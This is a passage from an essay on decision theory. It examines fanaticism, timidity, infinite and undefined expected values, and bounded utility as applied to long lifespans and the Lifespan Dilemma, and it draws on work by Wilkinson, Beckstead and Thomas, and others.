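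| Bonus coin and first heads | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, first toss | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads, second toss | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Heads, third toss | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Tails, first toss | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails, second toss | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails, third toss | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

X and Y each still have a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three and a 1/8 chance of seven. Yet together they always create as many lives as two copies of W, so together they can't be worse than those two copies. If only the number of happy lives matters, separability contradicts stochastic dominance.

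The argument against timidity needs separability only for prospects with finitely many possible results, and there it is consistent. Russell asks what could justify this limited principle other than the thought behind the general one, which has turned out to be false. The challenge is fair but may not be fatal, because a principle can fail in infinite cases and still hold in finite ones. For example, reordering the terms can change the sum of an infinite series but not of a finite one. Still, a defender of separability can no longer treat it as obvious.

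Russell's criticism of the Indology objection is more damaging. The objection relies on the principle that one option is no better than another if it would be no better whatever you learned. Fanatics must reject this principle too, because fanaticism implies that one can construct lotteries that are better than any of their possible results. Take two such lotteries that are independent, and make the prizes in one slightly larger, so that it is better. Its result will be some finite prize, and whatever that prize is, you will prefer the other lottery once you learn it. So fanatics can also predict that more information would change their minds, and Wilkinson's complaint applies to them too.

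Russell also tries to repair the objection with a weaker assumption that covers only a finite number of things one might learn. Combined with several other principles, including the one about adding a fixed amount of value, this assumption implies fanaticism about gains or about losses. Someone who is fanatical about losses prefers any certain finite loss to a tiny chance of a large enough loss.

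This repair is incomplete for survival because it requires outcomes that are worse than nothing. Russell describes an agent for which *n* happy lives have a utility of −1/2ⁿ. Its utility never rises above zero, so the agent isn't fanatical. Adding the same number of lives to every outcome shrinks all differences in utility by the same factor, so the rankings don't change. An agent that cares only about how long it lives, and for which nothing is worse than immediate death, could use the same function for its years. It would then not need to study ancient Egypt, at least if it knew how much value to add. But each further stretch of life would be worth half as much as the one before.

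Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is false, and that every consistent position he has found is very strange. His results make it hard to defend fanaticism by saying that its critics break elegant general principles, because fanatics break them too. The results do much less to weaken the argument from the devil's trades, which relies on transitivity and on finite gambles that each look attractive on their own.

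### Fanaticism without expected value theory

Those trades don't assume that a gamble is worth its average payoff, so someone who rejects expected value theory can still end up a fanatic. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious agent gives extra weight to bad results. Such an agent can still give up a certain lifespan for a tiny chance of a long enough finite one. If it treats a chance of *p* as if it were *p*², and values years equally, it would give up 500 certain years for a 10⁻¹¹ chance of more than 5 × 10²⁴ years. An agent that maximises expected years would need only more than 5 × 10¹³.

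This agent also shows that a fanatic can refuse a particular long shot that expected value theory recommends. A 10⁻¹¹ chance of 10²⁰ years has an expected value of a billion years, but the cautious agent values it at about four days. More generally, a commenter on *Summary*, a plain-language version of Wilkinson's paper, points out that fanaticism guarantees only that some prize would be large enough to justify the gamble. In practical arguments about the far future, the size of the prize depends on facts about the universe, and showing that it is large enough requires a stronger rule about weighing risks.

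Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* gives an argument in which no individual has to trade the size of a benefit against its probability. A volcano threatens one person on a small island and four on a large one. A rescue boat is certain to reach the small island if it goes there, but has only a one in three chance of reaching the large one. Suppose first that nobody knows who is where, and each of the five is equally likely to be the person on the small island. Heading there gives everyone a 20% chance of survival. Heading for the large island gives everyone a 4/5 × 1/3 chance, about 27%, which is better for all of them. Learning who is on which island doesn't change how many people each choice would save. If it doesn't matter who survives, the large island is still the better choice.

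The same reasoning works for any numbers, as long as the expected number of survivors is greater. A one in a trillion chance of reaching the large island is worth taking if it has more than a trillion people on it and the other island has one. Even people who ignore tiny chances in their own lives should prefer a higher chance of surviving to a lower one, so they have little reason to object at the individual stage. Kowalczyk acknowledges that his premises also face problems when infinitely many people might be involved.

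His argument is probably the most persuasive case for fanaticism about numbers of people, but it doesn't extend to a single lifespan. When more people are on the large island, each of the five, or each of the trillion, has a better chance of being there, but adding years to the prize in option B doesn't improve anyone's chance of surviving the next ten seconds.

### Distrusting intuition and stopping anyway

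The simplest objection to fanaticism is that it seems plainly wrong. Wilkinson answers that people judge small probabilities very badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Beckstead and Thomas add that nobody can picture such enormous prizes, and that someone who hears the devil's offer will naturally suspect a trick or hallucination even if the story rules these out.

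These are good reasons not to rely on a feeling of absurdity, but they also apply to the feeling that makes the devil's trades attractive. That feeling is that 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years is hugely better than 10⁴⁹⁹⁹⁹, and no one can picture either number. The experiments also involve risks of around 1%, which people meet often enough to learn that ignoring them is a mistake. People could never learn this from experience about a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

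Kowalczyk gives a kinder explanation of the unease. Suppose a reliable expert tells you that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion people. If that estimate could be wrong by even 1 in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. You should doubt that the donation is better than saving one person for certain, even if fanaticism is true. This explanation helps with actual offers, because their probabilities are never exact. But it doesn't help if the donation could save more than four times as many people, because even the lowest estimate would then give more than one expected life.

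Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value gives better results on average only when people can repeat their gambles, and a person has just one life. Wilkinson concedes that this seems a good reason to reject long shots when only one's own life is at stake. He disputes the objection only for morality, where many people make separate choices and even very unlikely successes can occur somewhere. His concession matters a great deal to the choice between options A and B, because a person who takes option B will almost certainly die before she can try anything else.

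One reader of *The Lifespan Dilemma* recommended refusing some step at random, on the grounds that human motives don't make sense as a whole and so people have to draw a lot of arbitrary lines. An arbitrary line can still be worth drawing, even though someone who refuses the thousandth trade has already accepted the 999th, which was almost the same. Speed limits, for example, are useful even though they could be set a few miles an hour higher or lower. Beckstead and Thomas also mention that the threshold may be vague, which would explain why nobody can say exactly where the trades stop being worthwhile.

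Whether this answers the argument depends on what the person thinks of the trade she refuses. If she agrees that the next ticket is better but stops anyway, she has kept her life without denying fanaticism, because fanaticism is a claim about which prospects are better. Beckstead and Thomas do not insist that people always choose the best prospect, and Kowalczyk notes that transitivity is more controversial for what people ought to do than for what is better. If she thinks that the next ticket is worse, however much life it offers, she is timid and needs a reason why more years can't make up for such a small loss of probability.

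## Infinite lifespans and undefined expected values

Each of the devil's tickets offered a finite number of years, so a better chance of the same life always had a higher expected value. This isn't true of a life that never ends. If every year adds the same positive value, an endless life has infinite value, and multiplying infinity by any probability above zero still gives infinity. A 90% chance of living forever and a 0.001% chance therefore both have infinite expected value. They rank equally under expected value theory, although the first is 90,000 times as likely to succeed.

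The tie extends to ordinary choices, because few people can be completely certain that they will die. If staying in bed and jumping off a cliff each leave even a tiny chance of living forever, both options have the same infinite expected value.

A similar problem arises in ethics even without risk. Vallentyne (1994), in *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality*, supposes that time never ends and that every action produces some finite utility at each moment. Under suitable conditions, every action produces the same infinite total, so utilitarianism seems to permit everything, forbid everything or give no verdict. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, add that the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total of every option infinite or undefined.

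### Pascal's wager and infinity obsession

Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God, published in 1670, assumes that eternal life with God has infinite value. If so, a person should wager for God as long as the probability that God exists is above zero. But other choices tie with belief, which undermines the wager. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe also has an infinite expected value, and so does an unbeliever who might be converted next year.

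The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that infinite prizes also violate continuity, one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory. Continuity requires that, for any three prospects, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the three prospects are living forever, living for 500 years and dying immediately. A gamble between living forever and dying immediately is better than 500 certain years if it gives any chance of living forever, and worse if it gives none, so no probability makes the two equally good.

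Beckstead and Thomas prove that it is very hard to be fanatical about finite lifespans without also being fanatical about infinite ones. Suppose an agent would give up 500 certain years for a 10⁻¹¹ chance of some long but finite life. A 10⁻¹¹ chance of living forever is at least as good as that gamble, because it turns out at least as well whatever happens. By transitivity, it is better than the 500 years. The same steps work for any certain finite lifespan and any chance above zero, so the fanatic must agree with Pascal that any chance of living forever, however small, is better than any certain finite life. The proof doesn't use expected value theory, so it also applies to the cautious agent that treats a chance of *p* as if it were *p*².

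Beckstead and Thomas call the resulting view infinity obsession. It goes further than fanaticism, since a fanatic accepts a given probability only if the promised life is long enough. Someone obsessed with infinity prefers any chance of living forever, however small, to a finite life, unless she has proof that living forever is impossible.

### Ranking by the chance of never ending

An obvious way to break the tie is to rank prospects first by their chance of never ending, and to compare finite goods only when those chances are equal. This ranking is lexical, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

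| Prospect | Expected lifespan | Chance of never ending | Lexical rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of forever, otherwise death now | infinite | 90% | 1 |
| 0.001% chance of forever, otherwise 500 years | infinite | 0.001% | 2 |
| 0.001% chance of forever, otherwise death now | infinite | 0.001% | 3 |
| A certain million years | 1 million years | 0 | 4 |

Infinity obsession leads to this ranking with one further assumption. Suppose one treatment gives a patient a 51% chance of living forever and otherwise kills her, while another gives her a 50% chance of living forever and otherwise a million years of life. Suppose also that the first works whenever the second does. When the second works, the treatments are equally good. When it doesn't, the choice is between a 2% chance of living forever and a certain million years, and someone obsessed with infinity prefers the 2% chance. So the first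 treatment is never worse and is sometimes better. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that such a person must prefer the higher chance of an infinite prize, however good the finite alternative.

Theorists have expressed the ranking in numbers in several ways. In 1952 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed how to drop continuity and give each prospect a list of utilities, which the agent compares in order. Others use number systems that contain infinite numbers. If ω is the value of living forever, a 90% chance is worth 0.9ω and a 0.001% chance is worth 0.00001ω, and 500 years can't make up the infinite difference. The philosopher Paul Bartha instead measures prospects against one another. If a certain endless life scores 1 and immediate death scores 0, the two chances score 0.9 and 0.00001.

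### What Yudkowsky's preference implies

Yudkowsky says he loves life "without limit or upper bound". He would not swap an 80% chance of living forever, plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years, for an 80.0001% chance of any finite lifespan. *VNM expected utility theory* (Academian, 2010), a LessWrong post on von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, suggests that he may have a lexical ranking, in which immortality trumps any preference about finite lifespans. He would then refuse the swap because it would leave him no chance of living forever.

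One reader disagreed, because Yudkowsky doubts that infinite sets exist and uses infinity only as the limit of a sequence of finite values. In that case, Yudkowsky means that for every finite lifespan of *N* years there is a longer one of *M* years that he would accept in place of "forever". The reader noted that this preference is consistent with continuity, because the *M* required depends on how small the extra chance is. Academian replied that immortality needs no infinite sets, since it means there is no time at which one is dead. The reader thought this only hid the assumption that time goes on forever.

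The disagreement affects whether Yudkowsky's utility function can be bounded. It can be under a lexical ranking, since endless life can outrank finite lives whose value levels off, but not under the finite reading. With the function *y*/(*y* + 100), for example, no *M* is long enough once *N* exceeds about 800,000 googolplexes, because the additional years are worth too little to make up for a 0.0001% chance of getting only one googolplex. So if the reader understood him correctly, Yudkowsky was right to infer that his utility function is unbounded, and he is a fanatic about finite lifespans as well.

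### The price of a lexical ranking

If an agent ranks prospects lexically, with its chance of living forever first, no finite good can outweigh even the smallest change in that chance. It would give up a million happy years to raise the chance by one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰). One commenter on Academian's post imagined giving such an agent a wrapped box containing something it values, but infinitely less than its main goal. The agent wouldn't open the box, because it would do better to flap its arms in case the butterfly effect raised the chance of its main goal by one in a googol.

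Finite goods could still settle exact ties in the chance of immortality, but Academian accepts that these almost never happen. Another commenter therefore suggested treating differences too small to detect as ties. An agent that can't tell which option gives the better chance of immortality can then choose based on a finite good, such as better socks.

Academian thinks this works mainly when the agent has a deadline, since otherwise it should keep thinking until it finds a difference. Small losses also add up. If the agent can't detect differences below one in a million, and accepts 1,000 small treats that each lower its chance of immortality by half that much, it loses 0.05 percentage points in total, which is more than any number of treats is worth by its own standards.

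Another reader doubted that anyone's values have such a gap. The reader argued that there will always be a series of goods between socks and immortality, each comparable with the next, which makes socks comparable with immortality too. This objection is convincing for most pairs of goods but weaker for lifespans. Adding years to a life, even a googol at a time, never makes it endless, so at least one step in the series must jump from a finite life to an infinite one.

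The obsession might change behaviour less than one would expect. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that whatever helps humanity survive and flourish for a long time is probably also the best way to reach an infinite prize, if one is possible at all. But people's reasons for acting would change. The main reason not to smoke would be to live long enough for somebody to discover a source of infinite value, and lung cancer would be a relatively minor concern.

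They also describe a case in which the two aims lead to different choices. Our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and they are right. They can spend their resources on an excellent but finite utopia or on looking for infinite value anyway. If they are obsessed with infinity, they will probably put nearly everything into the search and continue as long as they have any doubt that it is impossible, which could be forever.

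### Putting off benefits forever

A patient agent with an endless life can also end up worse off when it takes no risks and every prize is finite. Suppose it can give up one unit of value on day 1 to get one unit on day 2 and another on day 3. On day 2 it can give up a unit to get one on day 4 and one on day 5. In general, giving up a unit on day *n* brings one on day 2*n* and one on day 2*n* + 1. The agent gets two units for one in each trade, so if it has no pure time preference, it should accept.

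| Trades accepted | Day 1 | Days 2–3 | Days 4–7 | Days 8–15 | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first | −1 | +1 each | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The first three | −1 | 0 | +1 each | 0 | +3 |
| The first seven | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 each | +7 |
| All, forever | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the agent accepts every trade, it gains one unit on each day after the first from an earlier trade, then gives that unit up. The unit lost on day 1 is never replaced, so the agent ends up worse off than if it had made no trades, even though each trade was an improvement.

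Discounting would stop the trading, because the delays keep growing. At 1% a year, two units more than about 70 years away are worth less than one unit now, so the agent would stop after about 70 years. An agent that knew when it would die would also stop, since trades made in the second half of its life would pay out after its death.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) describes a simpler version. Each day an agent can either collect a prize, which ends the game, or wait for a larger one. If the agent always does what looks best, it waits forever and gets nothing. Aiming only for a good enough prize doesn't solve the problem, because waiting always keeps one available.

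According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probably the only solution is to judge whole strategies rather than single choices. Never collecting is then clearly unacceptable, while collecting on any day when the prize is large enough is acceptable. The agent must pick such a day and keep to it, even though when that day comes, waiting one more day would be better.

### The overtaking criterion

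Comparing whole strategies requires a way to rank streams of value that never end. Economists including Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and David Gale worked on this problem in the 1960s, and philosophers later rediscovered it. Their main solution is the overtaking criterion, which compares the running totals of two streams. The first stream is at least as good as the second if, after some date, its running total is always at least as high. It is strictly better if the second stream is not also at least as good as the first.

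Under this criterion, an endless life with two units of value a day is better than one with one unit a day, even though both add up to infinity. It also gives sensible answers about the trades. Making the first seven trades eventually puts the agent permanently seven units ahead, while trading forever leaves it permanently one unit behind. But no plan is best, because eight trades overtake seven, nine overtake eight, and so on.

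The criterion can handle risk if it compares running totals of expected years lived. After *t* years, the 90% chance of living forever has provided 0.9*t* expected years and the 0.001% chance only 0.00001*t*. Likewise, the running total for a hazard that starts at 1% and halves every century overtakes the total for the hazard 1/(100 + *t*) in under 300 years, although both give an infinite expected lifespan. The drawback is still that even a slightly higher chance of never ending eventually overtakes any finite good.

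The criterion also makes the order of events matter. Compare two endless lives, with 1 for a good year and 0 for a neutral one:

1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

The first life is one good year ahead from the second year onwards, so the criterion ranks it higher. But both lives have infinitely many good years and infinitely many neutral ones, so the first life is a rearrangement of the second. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no theory can both count an extra good year as an improvement and treat every rearrangement as equally good. This resembles the conflict that Koopmans and Diamond found. The overtaking criterion ignores rearrangements that move only finitely many years, and ignoring those is probably all that someone without pure time preference needs.

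The overtaking criterion can't rank some lives. Suppose an endless life begins with one good year, followed by two bad years, four good ones, eight bad ones, and so on. The running total is 1, then −1, 3, −5 and 11, and it swings between positive and negative forever, so the criterion can't determine whether this life is better than dying at once.

Populations raise a further difficulty because people have no natural order in which to add them up. Tarsney and Wilkinson favour a more cautious principle. It sums the differences between two options person by person, weighted by probability, and ranks the options only if the order of adding doesn't affect the result. Under this principle, a 51% chance of creating infinitely many happy people is better than a 50% chance. But if the population would include infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, the principle can't rank the two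 chances. Tarsney and Wilkinson think some options may really be incomparable.

### A gamble better than any of its prizes

The problem remains even if we rule out endless lives. In a version of the St Petersburg gamble, which dates from 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. You live two years if heads comes up on the first toss, four if it first comes up on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. The coin is certain to land heads eventually, so your life will be finite.

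The gamble gives a 1/2 chance of living two years, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. Each possibility adds one year to the expected lifespan, and since there are infinitely many, the expected lifespan is infinite. An agent that ranks lifespans by expected years should therefore prefer the gamble to 500 certain years, or to a million. Yet half the people who accept it live only two years, and one in 512 lives more than 1,000.

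The infinite expectation comes entirely from extremely long lifespans. If nobody could live longer than 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) years, and any larger prize were reduced to that maximum, the gamble would have an expected lifespan of 101 years. Someone certain of this limit should take the 500 years.

Without a limit, the gamble is better than every possible result, like the lotteries in Russell's reply to the Indology objection. Suppose you own one of two equally good tickets for it and learn that yours gives you 1,048,576 years. You should want to swap it for the other ticket, whose result is still undecided, even though that ticket has a 75% chance of giving you four years or less. The same is true whatever result you get.

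A gamble that is better than each of its own prizes violates the very plausible dominance principle that one prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem affects all fanatics, including those who reject expected value theory. For any lifespan, fanaticism implies that a 1/2 chance of some longer life is better, that a 1/4 chance of a still longer life is better than having that longer life for certain, and so on. A single gamble that combines all these chances is at least as good as any one of them alone, so it is better than each of its own prizes.

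To avoid this result, a fanatic must deny either the dominance principle or the even more obvious claim that one prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The fanatic's best reply is probably that the principle fails only in infinite cases, a reply also open to defenders of separability. Beckstead and Thomas still consider the violation a serious problem, which an agent with bounded utility avoids.

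Comparing infinite expected values can also miss obvious improvements. The Petrograd gamble gives one more year than the St Petersburg gamble for every sequence of tosses, so it is clearly better, but both have the same infinite expected value. The philosopher Mark Colyvan therefore proposed averaging the differences between the gambles' outcomes instead of comparing the gambles' averages. The difference here is always one year, so his method ranks Petrograd higher by one year.

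### When the expected value does not exist

The Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published in 2004, has no expected value at all, not even an infinite one. The player again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, the prize is 2ⁿ/*n* units of value when *n* is odd, and the player loses that amount when *n* is even. Multiplying each result by its probability gives the series:

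1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

If you add the terms in this order, their sum approaches 0.69. It approaches 1.04 if you take two gains for every loss, and 0.35 if you take one gain for every two losses. You can reach any total by choosing the right order. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so it has no expected value.

The problem arises only if some outcomes are worse than nothing, such as long periods of misery. If an agent regards immediate death as the worst possible result and gives it a value of zero, all the terms are zero or positive, and the order in which they are added doesn't matter. The agent's expected values are then always defined, though they may be infinite.

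Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that every real option may, like the Pasadena game, have an undefined expected value, at least for someone who counts all lives equally, adds up their value and ranks options by the expected total. One reason is that somebody may someday run a Pasadena game with lives at stake. Any chance of this, however small, makes the expected value of the whole future undefined. Wilkinson doesn't rely on this argument, since we may know that nobody will ever run such a game.

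He relies more on a model of the distant future. If civilisation lasts long enough, it may spread to many clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry these so far apart that nothing that happens in one, even a disaster, can affect the others. In the model, each cluster may die out, but is at least as likely to found a new one.

Suppose civilisation starts with one cluster and the two chances are exactly equal. Civilisation is then certain to die out eventually. But because gains and losses balance, the expected number of clusters stays at one in every future year. Adding up these years gives an infinite expected amount of civilisation. Wilkinson also allows that life in the clusters might be mostly good or mostly miserable. The good futures then contribute plus infinity to the expected value, the miserable ones contribute minus infinity, and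 the sum is undefined. He calls a simplified version of this gamble the Aquila game.

Making good futures more likely than bad ones doesn't help, because both contributions remain infinite. To the objections that endless growth may be impossible and that some disasters could strike every cluster at once, Wilkinson answers that we don't know either claim to be true, and that any chance of the model being right is enough to make the overall expected value undefined. Tarsney and Wilkinson acknowledge substantial but inconclusive evidence that we can affect only a finite part of the universe, since nothing travels faster than light and the universe seems to be running down. The argument therefore works only if hypotheses with extremely low probabilities count in full, but anyone who ranks options by expected value alone accepts that.

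Wilkinson's fix is Invariant Value Theory. To value an option, we order its possible results from worst to best, cut off an equal share of the probability at each end, perhaps 1%, and calculate the expected value of what remains. We then repeat this with smaller and smaller cuts. If the answers approach a fixed number, that number is the option's value. If a gamble is symmetrical around zero, its gains and losses cancel at every stage, so its value is zero.

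To compare two options, Wilkinson matches their results worst with worst, median with median and best with best, then applies the same procedure to the differences. He tests this version on cases in which each option includes an Aquila game. The table assumes that good futures are more likely than bad ones. Relative Expectation Theory, a development of Colyvan's method, matches results in the same way but doesn't cut off the ends.

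| Choice | Expected value theory | Relative Expectation Theory | Wilkinson's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two breakfast cereals with the same effects | no ranking | equally good | equally good |
| Save a life now, or do nothing | no ranking | save the life | save the life |
| Make good futures likelier, or do nothing | no ranking | make them likelier | make them likelier |
| Reduce the risk of extinction, or do nothing | no ranking | no ranking | reduce the risk |

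Another proposal, by Kenny Easwaran, is to value a gamble at the average payoff it would approach over many repetitions. This works for the Pasadena game but not for the Aquila game, whose average payoff never approaches a fixed value.

The equal cuts may seem arbitrary, and changing them changes a gamble's value. If a gamble's results follow a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with a scale of 1,000 lives, equal cuts give it a value of zero, but cutting twice as much from the bottom as from the top would make it worth about 220 lives. Wilkinson defends equal cuts on the grounds that only they always put the value of a symmetrical gamble at its centre. His theory also violates independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. He replies that any theory that keeps independence must give up another very plausible principle.

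Wilkinson's theory restores a ranking of real options. But under this theory, if good futures are more likely than bad ones, even the slightest increase in the chance that humanity survives to play the Aquila game is worth more than any finite benefit to people alive today, even though no possible future has infinite value. Wilkinson suspects that any faithful extension of expected value theory will have the same result.

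Wilkinson also considers replacing expected value with the expectation of a utility function that flattens out for very good and very bad futures. If the function flattens out enough, the extreme results no longer dominate, and every option has a finite expected utility.

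## Placing an upper limit on the value of survival

A utility function that flattens out also blocks the long shot in a single life. Suppose an agent values *T* more years of life at

u(*T*) = 1 − e^(−*T*/1000)

Immediate death is worth 0, and an endless life is worth 1, the maximum. Five hundred certain years are worth 1 − e^(−0.5), or 0.39. A chance *p* of any longer life is worth at most *p*, so a chance below 39% never beats the 500 certain years, however long the life. With *p* at 1 in 100 billion, the argument for fanaticism works only if some lifespan is worth more than 39 billion, far above the maximum of 1. To this agent, option B is worth about as much as a third of a second of certain life.

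The agent isn't cautious in general. If it has *T* certain years, the largest risk of immediate death it will accept for an endless life is e^(−*T*/1000):

| Certain years | Their utility | Largest risk worth taking for an endless life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 40 | 0.039 | 96.1% |
| 500 | 0.393 | 60.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.0045% |

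With 40 years left, it would risk them all for a 1 in 25 chance of living forever. It becomes cautious only when it has thousands of years to lose.

### Discounting puts a ceiling on value too

An agent that discounts at a constant rate has a utility function of the same shape. Suppose every year of life is equally good and the discount rate is 0.1% a year. A year of life *t* years ahead then has a weight of e^(−0.001*t*). Adding up these weights from now until year *T* gives

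1000 × (1 − e^(−*T*/1000))

which is 1,000 times the function above. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes no choices, so the two agents always agree when lives differ only in length. Discounting is therefore one way of bounding value.

The agents disagree when there is a gap in a life, such as a dreamless sleep of a million years. The discounting agent gives almost no weight to the years after the gap. An agent with no pure time preference can give them full weight, because for this agent the value of a year falls with the number of good years before it, not with its date.

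Without discounting, a ceiling needs a different justification. It also implies that late years add very little value. Under the function above, the ten-thousandth year adds only as much value as the first 24 minutes, even if the person enjoys it as much as her first year.

### Boredom

The best-known justification comes from Bernard Williams's *The Makropulos Case* (1973). Its title refers to a play by Karel Čapek in which an elixir of life has kept a woman at age 42 for 300 years. Everything now bores her, and she refuses another dose.

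Williams thought her boredom was no accident. Some desires, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up, give people a reason to go on living. He called these categorical desires. A person with a fixed character can have only so many of them, and in a long enough life she will satisfy them or lose interest. If her character changes so much that she acquires completely different desires, it is unclear why she should look forward to that future now.

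If Williams is right, extra years eventually become bad, which is a stronger claim than saying that each extra year adds less value. But his argument doesn't show that the value of happy years has an upper limit, because the devil's tickets are for happy years and a bored person isn't happy. It gives us a reason to doubt that anyone could provide a million happy years, so it counts mainly against the premise that there is a real chance of getting them.

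If there is any chance that Williams is wrong about immortality, a tiny chance of a very long life could still be worth pursuing. Tsuruta, in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, concludes that an immortal life can be desirable. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's thesis, in which some people with special psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

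Even the weaker thesis doesn't cap expected value. Suppose you have a 1% chance of being such a person, and you can end your life if you become bored. The gamble then keeps at least a hundredth of its value, and a lifespan 100 times as long makes up for the loss. If you can't end your life, though, the gamble may be terrible, because you would probably be bored for as long as you lived. So it matters that the blog essay *Is death bad?*, which regards death as bad for most people, defends only the freedom to postpone death and not compulsory immortality.

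### Running out of new experiences

A milder argument is that repeated experiences add less to a life. *Is death bad?* gives the example of winning an Olympic gold medal twice, which is probably not twice as satisfying as winning once. According to the essay, this is less clearly true of pleasure, since people report being happiest around their 70s, and the overall decline is probably not large.

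It suggests measuring the decline by asking people whether they prefer 25 more healthy years for certain, or a 50% chance of 60 healthy years and a 50% chance of imminent death. If someone is indifferent and their utility function has the same form as the one above, the 1,000 in the formula becomes about 88. That person would refuse a 0.1% risk for any gain after about 610 years.

But these answers can't show that there is a ceiling. An agent in Bostrom's concave model also prefers the 25 certain years, even though the model's value function, the number of years raised to the power of 0.74, grows without limit. Dislike of risk could also affect the answers, as the essay notes.

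The value of later years also has to fall quickly for their total to stay below a ceiling. If the second century of life is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the total still grows without limit, though after a million centuries it is only about 14 times the value of the first. If every happy year is worth at least 1% as much as the first, a million of them are worth at least 10,000 times as much as the first.

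New experiences need not run out, either. Other people will go on writing music and making discoveries, and someone who lives long enough may forget a favourite novel and enjoy it again as if it were new. A mind of fixed size has only finitely many possible states, so it can't have new experiences forever. But even one megabyte of memory has about 10^2,400,000 states, far more than the number of years on the devil's last ticket. Although most of those states would not be experiences worth having, the supply of worthwhile ones is not obviously too small, and the salesman in the Lifespan Dilemma guarantees enough memory.

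The better argument for a ceiling is that the value of a life may depend on what the person achieves and how the parts of her life fit together, rather than on the sum of its good moments. If so, endless repetition may add almost nothing, even if she enjoys it. Someone who thinks that happiness itself makes a life good can't use this argument.

### Other people's lives, and suffering

None of these reasons applies to additional people. The trillionth person is as new to life as the first and has her own projects to finish. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that each additional happy life must count as much as the last, because anything else would be morally arbitrary. *In Defense of Timidity* also rejects fanaticism but does not adopt an upper limit on value. It finds it highly implausible that our own lives would be worth less if we learned that far more people had lived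 in the past than we thought.

A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to believe. Beckstead and Thomas observe that additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, compares two options whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. On tails, the first option gives one person a lollipop and the second gives lollipops to two people. On heads, the first creates many unhappy lives and the second creates vastly more. If badness has a limit and the first group of unhappy lives is already close to it, the extra lollipop can make the second option better.

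If an agent puts a ceiling on the value of good years but no limit on the badness of bad ones, no chance of misery is small enough to ignore. Suppose every very long life has a one in a trillion chance of turning into misery that the person can't escape. If that misery could last long enough, even this small chance of it would outweigh everything good in the life. The agent should then prefer to die now, even though the ceiling prevents fanaticism about living longer.

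### What the agent turns down

An upper limit also has odd results within a single life. If the agent above is certain to live 10,000 years, it refuses a 0.1% risk of death for any gain, including immortality. It would turn down a trillion more years to avoid a one-time risk of death of about 0.07%, which a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country faces every year.

You might reply that someone with 10,000 years has a lot to lose, so even a small risk is serious. Beckstead and Thomas answer this with an argument about payoffs that are already unlikely. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working and will save 1,000 people if it does. An engineer offers to change it so that, when it works, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving only 999. This looks much better. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and so on.

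After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, this must be better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid view denies this in at least one case of this kind, so it must reject at least one of the changes. Rejecting that change preserves only a tiny extra chance of saving anyone, when success was already unlikely.

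The same thing happens with years of life under the function above. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of living 10,000 years and otherwise dies now. It accepts a first change, which gives it a 9.9% chance of 100,000 years and a 0.1% chance of 9,999. A second change would raise the 100,000 years to a million and lower the 9,999 to 9,998. The agent refuses, and so gives up a 9.9% chance of 900,000 extra years to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing one year, because living 100,000 years already has nearly the maximum value.

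Beckstead and Thomas also describe a fair coin toss in which heads brings 10¹⁰ happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already very close to the upper limit, an agent should refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if doing so would add one second of misery to the tails outcome. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so nobody can defend the refusal as a sensible way to ignore tiny chances.

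### Distant people

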